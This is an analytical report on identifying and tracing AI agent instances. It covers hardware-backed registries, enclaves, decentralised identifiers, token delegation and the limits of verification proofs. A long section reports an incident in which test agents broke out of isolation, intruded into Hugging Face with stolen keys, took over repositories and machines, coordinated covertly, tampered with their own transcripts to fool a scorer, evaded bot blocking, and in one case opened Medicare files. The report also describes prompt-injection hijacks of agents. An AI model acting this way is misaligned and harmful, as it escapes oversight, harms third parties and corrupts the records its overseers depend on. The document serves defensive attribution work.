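However, the airline can't tell from a signature whether the key is stored in the chip or in an ordinary file, so the chip has to prove that it holds the key. The chip always derives the same Endorsement Key from a secret seed, and the manufacturer certifies the public half of that key. The Endorsement Key only decrypts, so the agent signs with a second key, called an Attestation Key.

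Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, sets out a way to prove that both keys are in the same chip. In simplified form, a company that enrols agents, called a registrar, does the following:

1. It gets the manufacturer's certificate for the Endorsement Key and checks it against a list of accepted manufacturers.
2. It encrypts a random secret with the public half of that key. Only the chip can decrypt the secret, and it never passes the secret to the agent's software. The registrar and the chip then derive a shared session key from it.
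3. It orders the chip to derive its Endorsement Key again. The chip protects its answer with the session key, and the registrar checks that the answer matches the certificate.
4. It orders the chip to create the Attestation Key from a fixed template, which requires the private half to originate in the chip and stay there. The chip protects this answer in the same way.
5. It computes a hash of the public Endorsement Key and asks a central registry whether another identity has ever used that chip.

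The agent's software relays these messages but can't forge the answers, because it never learns the session key. A signature made with the Attestation Key wouldn't prove that the key is in a chip, since software could sign the same message with a key stored in a file. The agent's software must also check each command before relaying it, because a dishonest registrar could use the session to send the chip other commands.

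Drake's own registrar still enrols chips with an earlier proof, and he has measured this procedure only in a proof of concept on four TPMs.

### A permanent name for an agent

Drake's draft uses such chips to support an identifier that never expires and that nobody can assign to another agent. His sample looks like this:

```
urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg
```

The 20 letters are random consonants, so nobody can register thousands of agents in the hope of getting an attractive name. The scheme is organised like the internet's domain name system. Competing registrars enrol agents and issue tokens, a single registry records every identity and its devices, and a governance body decides which hardware manufacturers to accept.

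Not every agent has access to a TPM, so the draft defines five tiers.

| Tier | Where the key is | What the tier shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Nobody can easily extract the key, and the chip supports only one identity |
| Portable | A smart card or a security token such as a YubiKey | The same, for the card or token |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | The key is hard to extract, if the vendor confirms where it is |
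| Virtual | A virtual TPM or a cloud key service | Protection depends on the cloud operator |
| Declared | Ordinary software | The agent has a key |

To visit the airline, the agent signs a fresh challenge from its registrar and receives a token that contains its identifier, tier and public key. Drake suggests a lifetime of five minutes. The airline then requires the agent to sign each request with the matching private key, or to use mutual TLS. The signature must cover the method, the full address, the token and a digest of any body, and the airline must refuse a repeated nonce. A stolen token is useless without the chip, as with DPoP when the key is in hardware. The airline must also check the registry to see which registrar may vouch for this agent, since otherwise any registrar could issue tokens in the agent's name.

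The identifier belongs to what Drake calls an "autonomous actor", which he says is not the same as every running instance. A physical server normally supports one sovereign identity, so if the travel company ran hundreds of chats on it, they would share that identity unless the company bought more tokens. One identity can also have several active devices, for backup or extra capacity. The airline can tell these devices apart by the public key in the token, but not by the identifier. An agent can irreversibly lock its identity to one device, which Drake suggests an authority might require for surgical robots.

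This is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Drake runs the registrar 1id.com, the reference registry, and both services that the draft lists as relying parties (an email service and a chat platform for agents). He has a commercial interest in the scheme because registrars may charge for readable names, though basic identities are free. He describes his registrar as a beta and gives no figures for its use. He acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware keys and the registry couldn't detect it, which is a serious weakness.

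### From "hardware-anchored" to "durable"

The draft's title promised "hardware-anchored identity" in version 03 and promises "durable identity" in version 05. The table compares the two.

| Version 03 (23 May 2026) | Version 05 (27 October 2026) | Reason given in version 05 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating N identities requires N physical devices | This applies only to physical TPMs, cards and tokens | With the other tiers, the holder or cloud operator can often create more keys |
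| Virtual TPMs are among the "physical" components | Virtual TPMs have a separate, lower tier | A hypervisor or cloud operator controls their creation |
| Several registries may operate | One registry serves all real agents | One chip could otherwise get an identity from each registry |
| DPoP is the alternative to mutual TLS | HTTP Message Signatures replace DPoP | They cover the full address, including the query |

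In version 03, Drake called physical hardware the one property of a computer that "no software can fake". But a virtual TPM is software, so it can't guarantee one device per identity. A chip can make a key hard to copy and can limit how many identities one person creates. Version 05 separates these two benefits, which the older text combined. An enclave may provide the first without the second, so Drake now wants the tier to state exactly what the evidence shows instead of letting people infer it from the word "hardware".

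Identities could outlast their hardware even before the title changed. Version 03 called them permanent and included rules for moving them to another device. Version 05 puts this permanence first and treats the chip as replaceable evidence.

### Cloud machines and lost devices

Most of the travel company's agents would not qualify for the top tiers because they run on rented virtual machines, where any TPM is virtual and created by the cloud provider's software. The provider can create as many virtual TPMs as it likes, and may be able to copy one along with the rest of the machine. A virtual TPM can still protect the key from an ordinary intruder on machine 12, but the airline has to trust the cloud provider as well.

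If the agent moves from machine 12 to machine 13, it first proves control of its current key, then enrols a key on the new machine. The registry adds the new key and permanently disables the old one in a single step. If machine 12 disappears before the agent has done this, only another enrolled device can authorise the change. An agent in the cloud can't use a YubiKey enrolled in the portable tier as that backup, because Drake doesn't allow an identity to combine virtual and physical tiers. He wants to prevent a weaker key from being used to control an identity with a stronger one.

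These rules suit a long-lived server better than short-lived machines. An agent that moved every day would add 365 permanent entries to its record each year, and the registry must limit the number of devices per identity. A company could avoid this by having the agent use a key service that stays in place while the agent moves, but the key would no longer show which machine the agent is running on.

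If a customer loses her only enrolled device, nobody can restore control of the identity, even with a receipt or proof of ownership. Drake chose this so that an attacker can't take over an identity by claiming to have lost a device and switching to a new one. The agent's record and reputation remain in the registry, but the agent can't use them.

A stolen device is worse, because whoever holds it may be able to sign. The customer can disable it if she has a backup. Before selling a laptop, she should disable its key or retire the identity. The next owner then can't use that chip for a sovereign identity. A TPM can generate a new seed, but the new Endorsement Key is accepted only if the manufacturer certifies it.

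### What a permanent identifier reveals

Chan and colleagues worried that an instance's ID could work like a cookie. A permanent identifier increases this risk because it outlasts every chat and computer. Suppose the customer's household agent uses one identity to book flights, order medicine and pay bills for ten years. Companies that compare their logs could link these transactions, even if none of them knows her name. She could switch to a new identity, but in the top tiers that requires another chip or token.

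Drake acknowledges that the identifier is "a strong correlator" and may indirectly expose information about the agent's user. His draft keeps the hashes of hardware keys out of public lookups, requires the registry to encrypt them, and allows minimal public entries. These rules protect the registry's data but don't stop two shops from comparing identifiers. The draft also allows an agent to prove its tier without revealing its identifier, but leaves the method to other specifications. Such a proof would suit a website that only wants to limit the number of fake agents.

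### Enclaves and measurements

A TPM protects the key but doesn't by itself show which program is requesting a signature. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, runs a program in memory that the rest of the machine should not be able to read or change. The processor hashes what it loads there and can sign a report containing that hash, called a measurement.

In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026), an issuer binds this measurement to the token that authorises an action, so that another process on the machine can't reuse the token. For example, the program can create a key pair inside the enclave and include the public key in the signed report. If the measurement matches the expected one, the issuer puts the measurement and the public key into a token. The airline then accepts the token only with a signature made with the matching private key. The key is needed because two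 copies of a program have the same measurement.

The measurement covers only what runs inside the enclave. In Sharma's design, the language model runs outside the enclave, on an ordinary graphics processor, and a filter inside it blocks forbidden actions as the model writes them. A correct measurement would therefore show that the approved filter was running, but not which model it was filtering or what that model had read. Sharma also notes that a permitted action can still be harmful.

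Checking a report takes at least 200 milliseconds, so Sharma's system does it once per period (60 seconds in a hospital example) and relies on the stored result for checks in between. She aims to keep each of those under a millisecond but hasn't measured them on real hardware. Confidential cloud machines cost 10% to 20% more than ordinary ones.

All of this assumes that the processor is sound. Sharma describes StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in 2026 that affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and can let an attacker interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine. Operators need a firmware update to fix it. A relying party that checks only the program's measurement could miss such an attack.

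Some computers can't prove to an outside registrar that a key is in their enclave. For these computers, Drake's draft allows a registrar to accept the first key an agent presents and check only that later signatures come from the same key. His registrar does this for Apple devices. A software key could also pass this check, so he forbids relying parties from treating the enclave tier alone as proof that nobody can extract the key.

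### Decentralised identifiers

Drake's scheme depends on a central registry, but a decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates from a public key without a central authority. Ramil and colleagues describe it as a web-style identifier that leads to a DID document, which lists the owner's public keys and the addresses where others can reach the owner. Many systems store these documents on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. An agent shows that a DID belongs to it by proving that it holds the matching private key.

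DIDs suit agents that appear and disappear on many platforms that share no registrar. But Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid DIDs and copy models at almost no cost, so DIDs don't limit how many agents one person creates. A DID also doesn't show what the agent is. To show that, an agent presents verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by an issuer, such as an auditor's report that the agent passed a certain test.

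### AgentDID's tests of a running agent

A credential may be months old, while an agent's memory and tools change from minute to minute. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines decentralized identifiers (DIDs) with tests run when two agents meet, such as a travel company's agent and an airline's.

The travel company first creates two key pairs. It uses the administrative key to manage the DID, for example to replace a lost key, and gives the operational key to the agent for everyday signatures. The agent then requests credentials from an issuer. The issuer checks who created the agent, tries the tools it claims to have, runs benchmark tests and confirms which language model it uses.

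The check on the model relies on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. Only someone with a secret value can add the pattern, but anyone can detect it with public data. The issuer sends a new prompt and looks for the watermark in the answer. Finding it shows that the claimed model wrote the text, but not that the model belongs to this agent, which could have forwarded the prompt to the same model elsewhere. The issuer runs this check before it grants the credential, so an agent could change models afterward.

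When the two agents meet, the airline's agent performs three checks:

1. **Identity.** It sends a nonce. The travel agent returns its credentials with the nonce and signs them all. The airline's agent looks up the DID, verifies the signature, and checks that each credential comes from an issuer it trusts, names this agent and hasn't expired.
2. **Readiness.** It sets a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a new text, finding today's date with one tool and computing the text's hash with another. A language model judges whether the answer agrees with what the tools returned.
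3. **Context.** Each agent hashes its record of their shared history, after putting the data into a standard order and removing spaces. The travel agent signs its hash and sends it. If the hashes differ, at least one agent has lost or changed something.

The context check catches ordinary faults well. If the travel agent restarts and loses the record that the airline quoted a $90 fee, its hash will no longer match. But the airline's agent can only hash information it has, so the comparison leaves out the travel agent's private memory, its instructions from the customer and the web pages it has read, unless the travel agent has shared them.

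### What the forgery theorem leaves out

Xu and colleagues support the design with a theorem. They consider an attacker with realistic computing power who may control the network and any number of agents, and an honest agent that performs the checks. An attacker succeeds by getting this agent to accept either a false identity or a false state. The claim is

Pr[the honest agent accepts a forgery] ≤ negl(λ),

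where λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for any fixed power c. The theorem assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, that the credential system is sound, that the watermark is secure, and that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. The model also assumes that whoever creates the agent's identity and whoever issues its credentials act correctly, and the proof relies on the DID lookup returning the right key.

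The proof's treatment of identity is sensible when the attacker doesn't have the key. To impersonate the travel agent, he would have to forge its signature, forge a credential or change the key in its DID document, and each would violate one of the proof's assumptions. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who has copied the key. Xu and colleagues' prototype stores private keys in a local file, so someone who copies the disk and can unlock the file can impersonate the agent.

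The argument about state has a larger gap, because a hijacked agent keeps its key and saved messages. If a web page hijacks the travel agent and the airline's agent then asks for a hash of their conversation, the travel agent can still compute the correct hash and sign it, even though its model is now following an attacker's instructions.

The proof treats a signature on a hash that doesn't come from the agent's actual context as a forgery, and so as practically impossible. But unforgeability only restricts anyone without the key. A compromised agent can sign any hash with its own key, and Xu and colleagues list compromised agents among the threats. The theorem's assumptions can therefore all be true while the airline's agent accepts a false state.

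The readiness task doesn't close this gap. The proof defines readiness by what an outsider can observe, so an agent that completes the task in time counts as ready. A hijacked agent can still summarise a text and look up the date. Its watermark would also be unchanged, because a prompt injection doesn't replace the model.

Drake states this limit more directly, writing that malware on the right machine may use the protected key, and that his system still attributes the act but does not make the agent behave safely. Ramil and colleagues instead propose comparing an agent's behaviour with its declared properties. In their example, an agent that should answer within 200 milliseconds takes 220 over 30 days. They list both overloaded hardware and malicious changes as possible causes. A hijack that lasts five minutes might also barely affect a 30-day figure.

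### The experiments

Xu and colleagues measured speed and cost on one virtual machine with 64 GB of memory, using an Ethereum test network for the DIDs and two Qwen models for the agents. They didn't report an attack on the system, so the results don't show how often the checks would catch an impostor.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering a DID (100 rounds) | 15.37 seconds, about $0.88 at average prices |
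| Identity check | About 6.5 seconds |
| Readiness task | Similar to the identity check |
| Context check | Under 1 second |
| All three checks | About 13.5 seconds |
| Completed checks per second | 0.07 with one pair of agents, 3.25 with 50 pairs |

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the blockchain and for the language model's answers. Hashing even a history of 10 million tokens, about 40 MB of text, took only milliseconds. The total time hardly changed between one pair and 50 pairs, which is encouraging, but 50 pairs is far short of the millions of agents in the paper's opening question. For an agent that runs for ten seconds to look up a fare, both registration and the full set of checks would take longer than the task.

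### One agent becomes two

Suppose an engineer copies instance 48213 from machine 12 to machine 13 at 14:00 and leaves both the original (A) and the copy (B) running. At 14:05, B reads a hostile web page and tries to book the wrong flight. The identifier's design determines what the airline learns.

| Design | What the airline receives from B |
|---|---|
| Key in a file, with or without a DID | A valid signature under A's identifier |
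| Key in a physical TPM | No valid signature, unless the company has also enrolled machine 13 |
| Key in a virtual TPM | A valid signature if the cloud provider copied the virtual chip too |
| Key created inside an enclave | The right measurement but a new key, so A's token fails |
| AgentDID's context check | A matching hash if B's record of the conversation is still up to date |

The physical TPM gives the clearest result, but it identifies the machine that signed, not the copy that requested the signature. If B can reach machine 12 over the network and use its signing software, the airline will get a valid signature for B's request. If the company has enrolled machine 13 as a second device, B can sign by itself, and the airline will see one identifier with two different keys.

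AgentDID's check can distinguish the copies once their conversations with the airline differ. If A and the airline exchange another message at 14:03, B's hash will be out of date at 14:05. B can correct its hash by getting the message from A or a shared log. If neither copy has contacted the airline since 14:00, their hashes are identical. The hostile page doesn't change B's hash because the airline never saw it.

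Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoulAuth* that an AI system that runs for a long time and has to authenticate in its own name needs one lasting identity, which they call an ActorIdentity. Changing a key, logging in again or moving to another machine doesn't create a new actor, and nobody may give a retired identifier to a different actor. Agents that exist only for one request don't need such an identity.

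This view works well for a move, where one copy stops and another continues. In a fork, it would make A and B the same actor, so B's wrong booking would become part of A's history. Chan and colleagues' rule for branches would give each copy its own identifier with a link to their shared past. That is more useful to the airline, which wants to stop B and let A finish. The lasting identity is more useful to someone judging the agent's record over several years, because a company couldn't erase complaints by starting a fresh copy.

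The two approaches can work together. Wang and colleagues distinguish between an actor's continuing identity and the trust that a service places in a particular login. The travel company could keep one lasting identifier, give A and B separate keys, and end B's sessions without ending A's. The airline would have to log the key as well as the identifier. Wang and colleagues report "partial conformance" for version 0.1.0 of their own software, and one of the gaps is in linking past events to the lasting identity.

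With Drake's system, an investigator could start from the identifier and key recorded in the airline's log. The registry permanently keeps each device's key and enrolment time, so she could find out which enrolled device signed the request. She would need authorised access, because public lookups omit device keys. If the engineer had copied the file containing the key, the registry would show a single key for both machines, and the investigator would have to rely on network addresses and the travel company's logs to tell A from B.

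## Tracing agents after the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

In July 2026, investigators had to tell apart more than a thousand running agents that shared two models. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They got out, found login keys that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, and used those keys and software flaws to reach private data and code.

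Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But it didn't know whose agents were responsible. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company couldn't determine which model the agents used, or whether that model ran at an AI company or on the attackers' own machines. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

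### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detects suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software repository, and shuts the repository down. |
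| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt repository. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to another ExploitGym test. They see no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find the link. |
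| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

Three matches connected the two investigations. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face keys among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those keys. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the host name of OpenAI's software repository. All three matches pointed to OpenAI's test environment, but none identified an agent.

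The discovery also depended on luck. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert on 19 July targeted its own systems and was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look. The host name could have led to OpenAI sooner, but OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection in their first conversation.

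Knowing the source of a problem doesn't always lead people to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew which test was responsible, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

### How investigators told 1,200 agents apart

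OpenAI's test environment had controls meant to address, among other risks, "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". Yet OpenAI gave many test runs the same credential for the software repository. The company removed it from new test runs on 5 and 6 July. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens that were valid for a year. These tokens were no better than the shared credential for telling agents apart.

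METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how investigators distinguished the agents. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, relied on data that OpenAI selected, and let OpenAI redact non-public information.

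The agents had made the task easier by talking to each other. They left messages in the software repository, where any of them could read and add to the list, and METR calls this their message board. Most used a name they had made up, often from the number of their task, such as PHASEONE10841. OpenAI also had a transcript of each agent's reasoning and actions. Investigators used the two sources together:

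1. OpenAI searched the transcripts for the board's location and the two letters with which agents began their messages. Out of tens of thousands of agents, this found 1,196 that had used the board between 7 and 13 July. Of these, 1,074 ran on an internal research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol.
2. METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. From the results, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.
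3. It traced further messages to the agents that wrote and read them, to work out who had given an instruction and who had followed it.

The transcripts identified the agents, and the invented names served mainly as an index to the transcripts. Hugging Face could not have identified agents this way, because it had no transcripts.

At first, METR could not reliably identify agents by their names. It took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project and was unsure whether each name referred to one agent. A second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 had chosen a similar name. The agents confused each other too. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action.

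Some agents then posted public keys next to their names and signed later messages with the matching private keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and the board contained 429 signed messages, less than 1% of its roughly 63,000 text messages. As with a decentralised identifier, the signature showed only that a message came from whoever had claimed the name. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

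To establish which agents took part in the attack, METR determined when each one first found the board, first wrote to it, and first joined the attack. Roughly 700 joined, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. METR cautions that some may have participated only briefly. It also delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and found that they made errors. The figure of 700 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many agents took part, but it would be a poor basis for accusing any particular agent.

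### Missing and altered records

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the containers in which agents ran sometimes reset, which erased recent entries. Some transcripts also ended early. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

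Events before 6 July are harder to check independently because the repository OpenAI rebuilt that day started without the old messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the newer board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to the repository. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

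Agents altered some of the transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check these for cheating, and they developed ways to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. METR found such changes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and every case it noticed was a small test. OpenAI, however, states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different logs, but METR gives an example from a transcript OpenAI supplied, in which a command that should have printed one word appears to have printed another. An investigator therefore needs at least one record from a system that the agent can't reach.

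### Presented, attached and demanded identifiers

Neither OpenAI nor METR says in its report whether an identifier for each agent instance would have helped. OpenAI's plan of action doesn't include such identifiers, though it does include a tool for stopping tests by workload, type of agent or task. The rest of this section is therefore analysis, not a finding by either organisation.

The answer depends on who adds the identifier to a request.

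| Identifier | Who is responsible for it | How an agent acting outside its instructions can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Presented | The agent sends it | Leave it out or use someone else's |
| Attached | The operator's network adds it as the request leaves | Find a route that bypasses the network's checks, or go through another machine |
| Demanded | The receiving service refuses requests without it | Steal a valid one, or find an entrance where the service doesn't ask |

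**Presented identifiers** would probably have done little at Hugging Face. The agents named themselves on the board because they needed replies, but they had no reason to name themselves to a company they were attacking. Instead, they used stolen keys belonging to Hugging Face's users. METR describes one agent that picked a key because its owner's account looked more established. A log of these requests would point to users who had nothing to do with the attack.

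OpenAI could have attached a signed instance identifier to every request that left its test environment. The system that attached it would have had to run well away from the agents, because on 9 July two of them gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Agents later stole the software repository's token-signing key and made themselves administrators. OpenAI eventually deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. If the same repository had issued the instance identifiers, the agents could have forged those too.

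A second problem would have been that agents reached the internet by getting the repository to fetch things for them. A gateway further out would have received those requests from the repository and attached the repository's name to them. To keep the agents distinguishable, each shared service would have had to authenticate the agent behind a request and pass on that agent's identifier.

Traffic from OpenAI carried a crude identifier, because it came from OpenAI's network addresses. METR reports that on 10 July, Hugging Face turned some of the agents away as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. The agents looked for ways around this and sent some of their traffic through a machine that an unrelated customer had rented from a cloud company. Hugging Face would then have received that machine's address, and it would not have received any identifier from OpenAI unless the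 machine forwarded it.

OpenAI's own gateway could still have logged which instance contacted the rented machine, and when. OpenAI's staff could then have begun on 17 July by searching that log for agents that had contacted Hugging Face or an unfamiliar relay during the attack.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working keys in a public dataset. It could not have used them if Hugging Face had required proof of possession for its users' keys, as described for the Drift theft. This would have blocked one route without Hugging Face needing to know anything about the agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends short-lived credentials, minimal permissions and monitoring of machine identities.

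Requiring an identifier at the point of entry would have helped less once the agents were inside. They ran commands on Hugging Face's own servers and used those servers' credentials, so their requests to other internal systems appeared to come from a legitimate machine.

An accurate identifier on every request would also have identified only the last agent in a chain of many. The agent that found the 14 keys posted them for others to use. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received instructions that originated with a single coordinator. Chan and colleagues' ancestor links would not have revealed this, because OpenAI had launched the agents separately. An investigator would have needed the agents' messages as well as their identifiers.

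Resetting a container returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. If the agent's identifier stayed the same after a reset, as it does when a chat is reloaded in Chan and colleagues' scheme, an investigator might trace a message to an agent that no longer had any record of writing it.

Attached identifiers could have shortened the week between the end of the attack and its attribution to OpenAI, and they would have saved METR much of the work of matching names to transcripts. They would have mattered less for stopping the agents, because hundreds were involved and OpenAI sensibly shut down the whole test. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. Identifiers would probably have changed nothing on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff already knew where the activity came from.

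### The Medicare portal

The second incident involved far less activity but took much longer to become known. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Of those 84 days, between 44 and 74 passed before OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was, and the remaining 10 to 40 passed before it told the government. The dates alone don't show whether the portal's staff had noticed anything themselves, or whether the portal's logs distinguished the agent from a human visitor.

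An identifier that OpenAI kept only in its own logs could have shortened the first delay if someone had been checking those logs for visits to government systems. It would not have shortened the second, because the government would still have had to wait for OpenAI to report.

If OpenAI's network had instead attached a signed identifier that reached the portal, the government could have discovered the visit without OpenAI's help, though someone would still have had to notice that a visitor had opened files it shouldn't have. The government would have had the operator's name from the first day, as with the signed web requests described earlier, and could have used the instance identifier to search for everything else the same agent had opened. Without an identifier, the two sides would have to match times and network addresses, which works only if both have kept detailed logs for 84 days.

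If the agent in the Medicare intrusion opened the files by mistake, it would have had no reason to hide, so an identifier it presented would have been more useful than at Hugging Face. If it knew it was exceeding its instructions, it might have left the identifier out.

The portal could require a login for the non-public files and refuse anyone without permission to read them. This would protect the files from both people and agents, without having to identify the instance making the request. Requiring an identifier from every visitor would have been impractical, since most are people using ordinary browsers.

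## One identity per task: what an audit gains and loses

An operator that gives each agent an identifier also has to decide how long it should last. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or ephemeral, for example dependent on its task. With a task-dependent identity, the travel company would create a new identifier and key whenever a customer gave its agent a job, and retire both when the agent finished. The agent would keep the same identifier for years if its identity were fixed.

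An investigator can look up an agent's past by its fixed name, but that one name covers thousands of unrelated jobs. Giving the agent a new name for each task separates the jobs, but may leave no evidence that the same agent did two of them. The concept paper covers agents inside an enterprise, which can keep a private list of which agent had which task name. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and choosing between fixed and per-task names is harder for those agents.

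### What NIST heard

NIST took comments from 5 February to 2 April and received over 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, as its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

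In its August blog post, which drew on the comments, NIST wrote that agents need their own unique identifiers, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them, and that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials. NIST followed this on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, people should be able to trace an agent to whoever launched it, its access should be temporary, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. This summary requires only the access to be temporary, so an agent's identifier could last longer.

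SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends separating an agent's persistent identity, which is tied to its organisation, hardware and software, from its "capabilities", which are permissions for one task or session. SpruceID sells identity software, but the distinction is useful whoever supplies the product. Temporary permissions limit what a thief can do, and the persistent identity preserves the agent's history. The split doesn't by itself reduce tracking, because every service still receives the same identity. It also doesn't separate two jobs that the agent does at once, unless the log also records which permission the agent used for each call.

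### A job with five agents and twenty calls

Suppose a storm cancels the customer's flight. She asks the travel company's agent to move her trip by a day and recover any money she is owed. This coordinating agent starts four sub-agents, which make 20 tool calls to three companies.

| Sub-agent | Airline | Hotel | Car hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Rooms | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
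| Cars | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Refunds | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **5** | **20** |

While looking for receipts, the refund agent reads an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions. In one of its three calls to the airline, it directs a $400 refund to a stranger's card. The customer complains the next day, and an investigator starts from the airline's log entry for that call.

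### Token exchange and transaction tokens

The refund agent needs a credential that covers only its part of the job. OAuth token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, is an established way to get one. A program sends an authorisation server the tokens it has and gets back a new one, usually with fewer permissions. The request can contain a subject token, which represents the person the work is for, and an actor token, which represents whoever will do it. Here the subject is the customer and the actor is the refund agent. If the airline's server trusts the issuer of both tokens, it might return a token with these contents:

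```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-7731",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "exp": 1790000300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "task-5e1c/refunds",
    "act": { "sub": "task-5e1c/coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" field names the customer. The "act" field names the current actor, and the "act" field inside it names the previous one, so the airline can see that the refund agent took over from the coordinator. Of the actors listed, RFC 8693 lets the airline consider only the current one when it decides whether to allow the request, and the earlier ones are included only for information.

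The standard doesn't require any of these names to be specific to a task, and the actor token is optional. If the travel company leaves it out, the new token may name only the customer. The airline's log will then show the refund as her own act, which is the problem South described in many existing services.

Transaction tokens, described in an IETF draft, are for requests that pass through many programs inside one company. A token service at the point of entry issues a short-lived signed token with a unique transaction number, and each program logs the number and passes the token on. The shared number would link the coordinator to its four sub-agents within the travel company. But the token is valid only inside one trust domain, so it wouldn't reach the airline, the hotel or the car hire company.

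### AIP: a chain that each agent signs

In token exchange, the authorisation server signs the whole token. The airline therefore has only the server's word that the coordinator passed the job to the refund agent. With the Agent Identity Protocol, which Prakash (2026) proposes in *AIP*, the coordinator signs that step itself. Its token is a series of blocks, and each agent that delegates work adds one. In simplified form, the refund agent's token would contain these:

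```
Block 0   signed by the customer's system
          to: coordinator      may: search, book, refund
          limit: $500          further delegations: up to 3
          expires: 14:30

Block 1   signed by the coordinator
          to: refund agent     may: refund
          limit: $400          reason: "claim for cancelled flight"

Block 2   signed by the refund agent when it finishes
          status: completed    result: <hash>    cost: $0.03
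```

The airline checks every signature and confirms that no block grants more than the block before it. It also rejects a chain that is too long or a delegation without a stated reason. It needs the public key of whoever signed the first block, but it doesn't have to contact an authorisation server.

For a short-lived sub-agent, the coordinator creates a new key pair, and the public key serves as the sub-agent's identifier. Nobody has to register the key, and the token expires within minutes, so the sub-agent has an identity for that task only. However, an investigator can't be sure who produced a signature, because the coordinator made the private key and could have kept a copy to sign as the sub-agent. If the sub-agent created its own key pair and sent the coordinator only the public key, a signature would point to the sub-agent alone.

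RFC 8693 provides a nested "act" field for recording the delegation chain in token exchange, although many tokens in practice leave no record of the original chain. Prakash describes this lack of a record as a feature of token exchange in general. The better argument for AIP is that each agent signs its own step.

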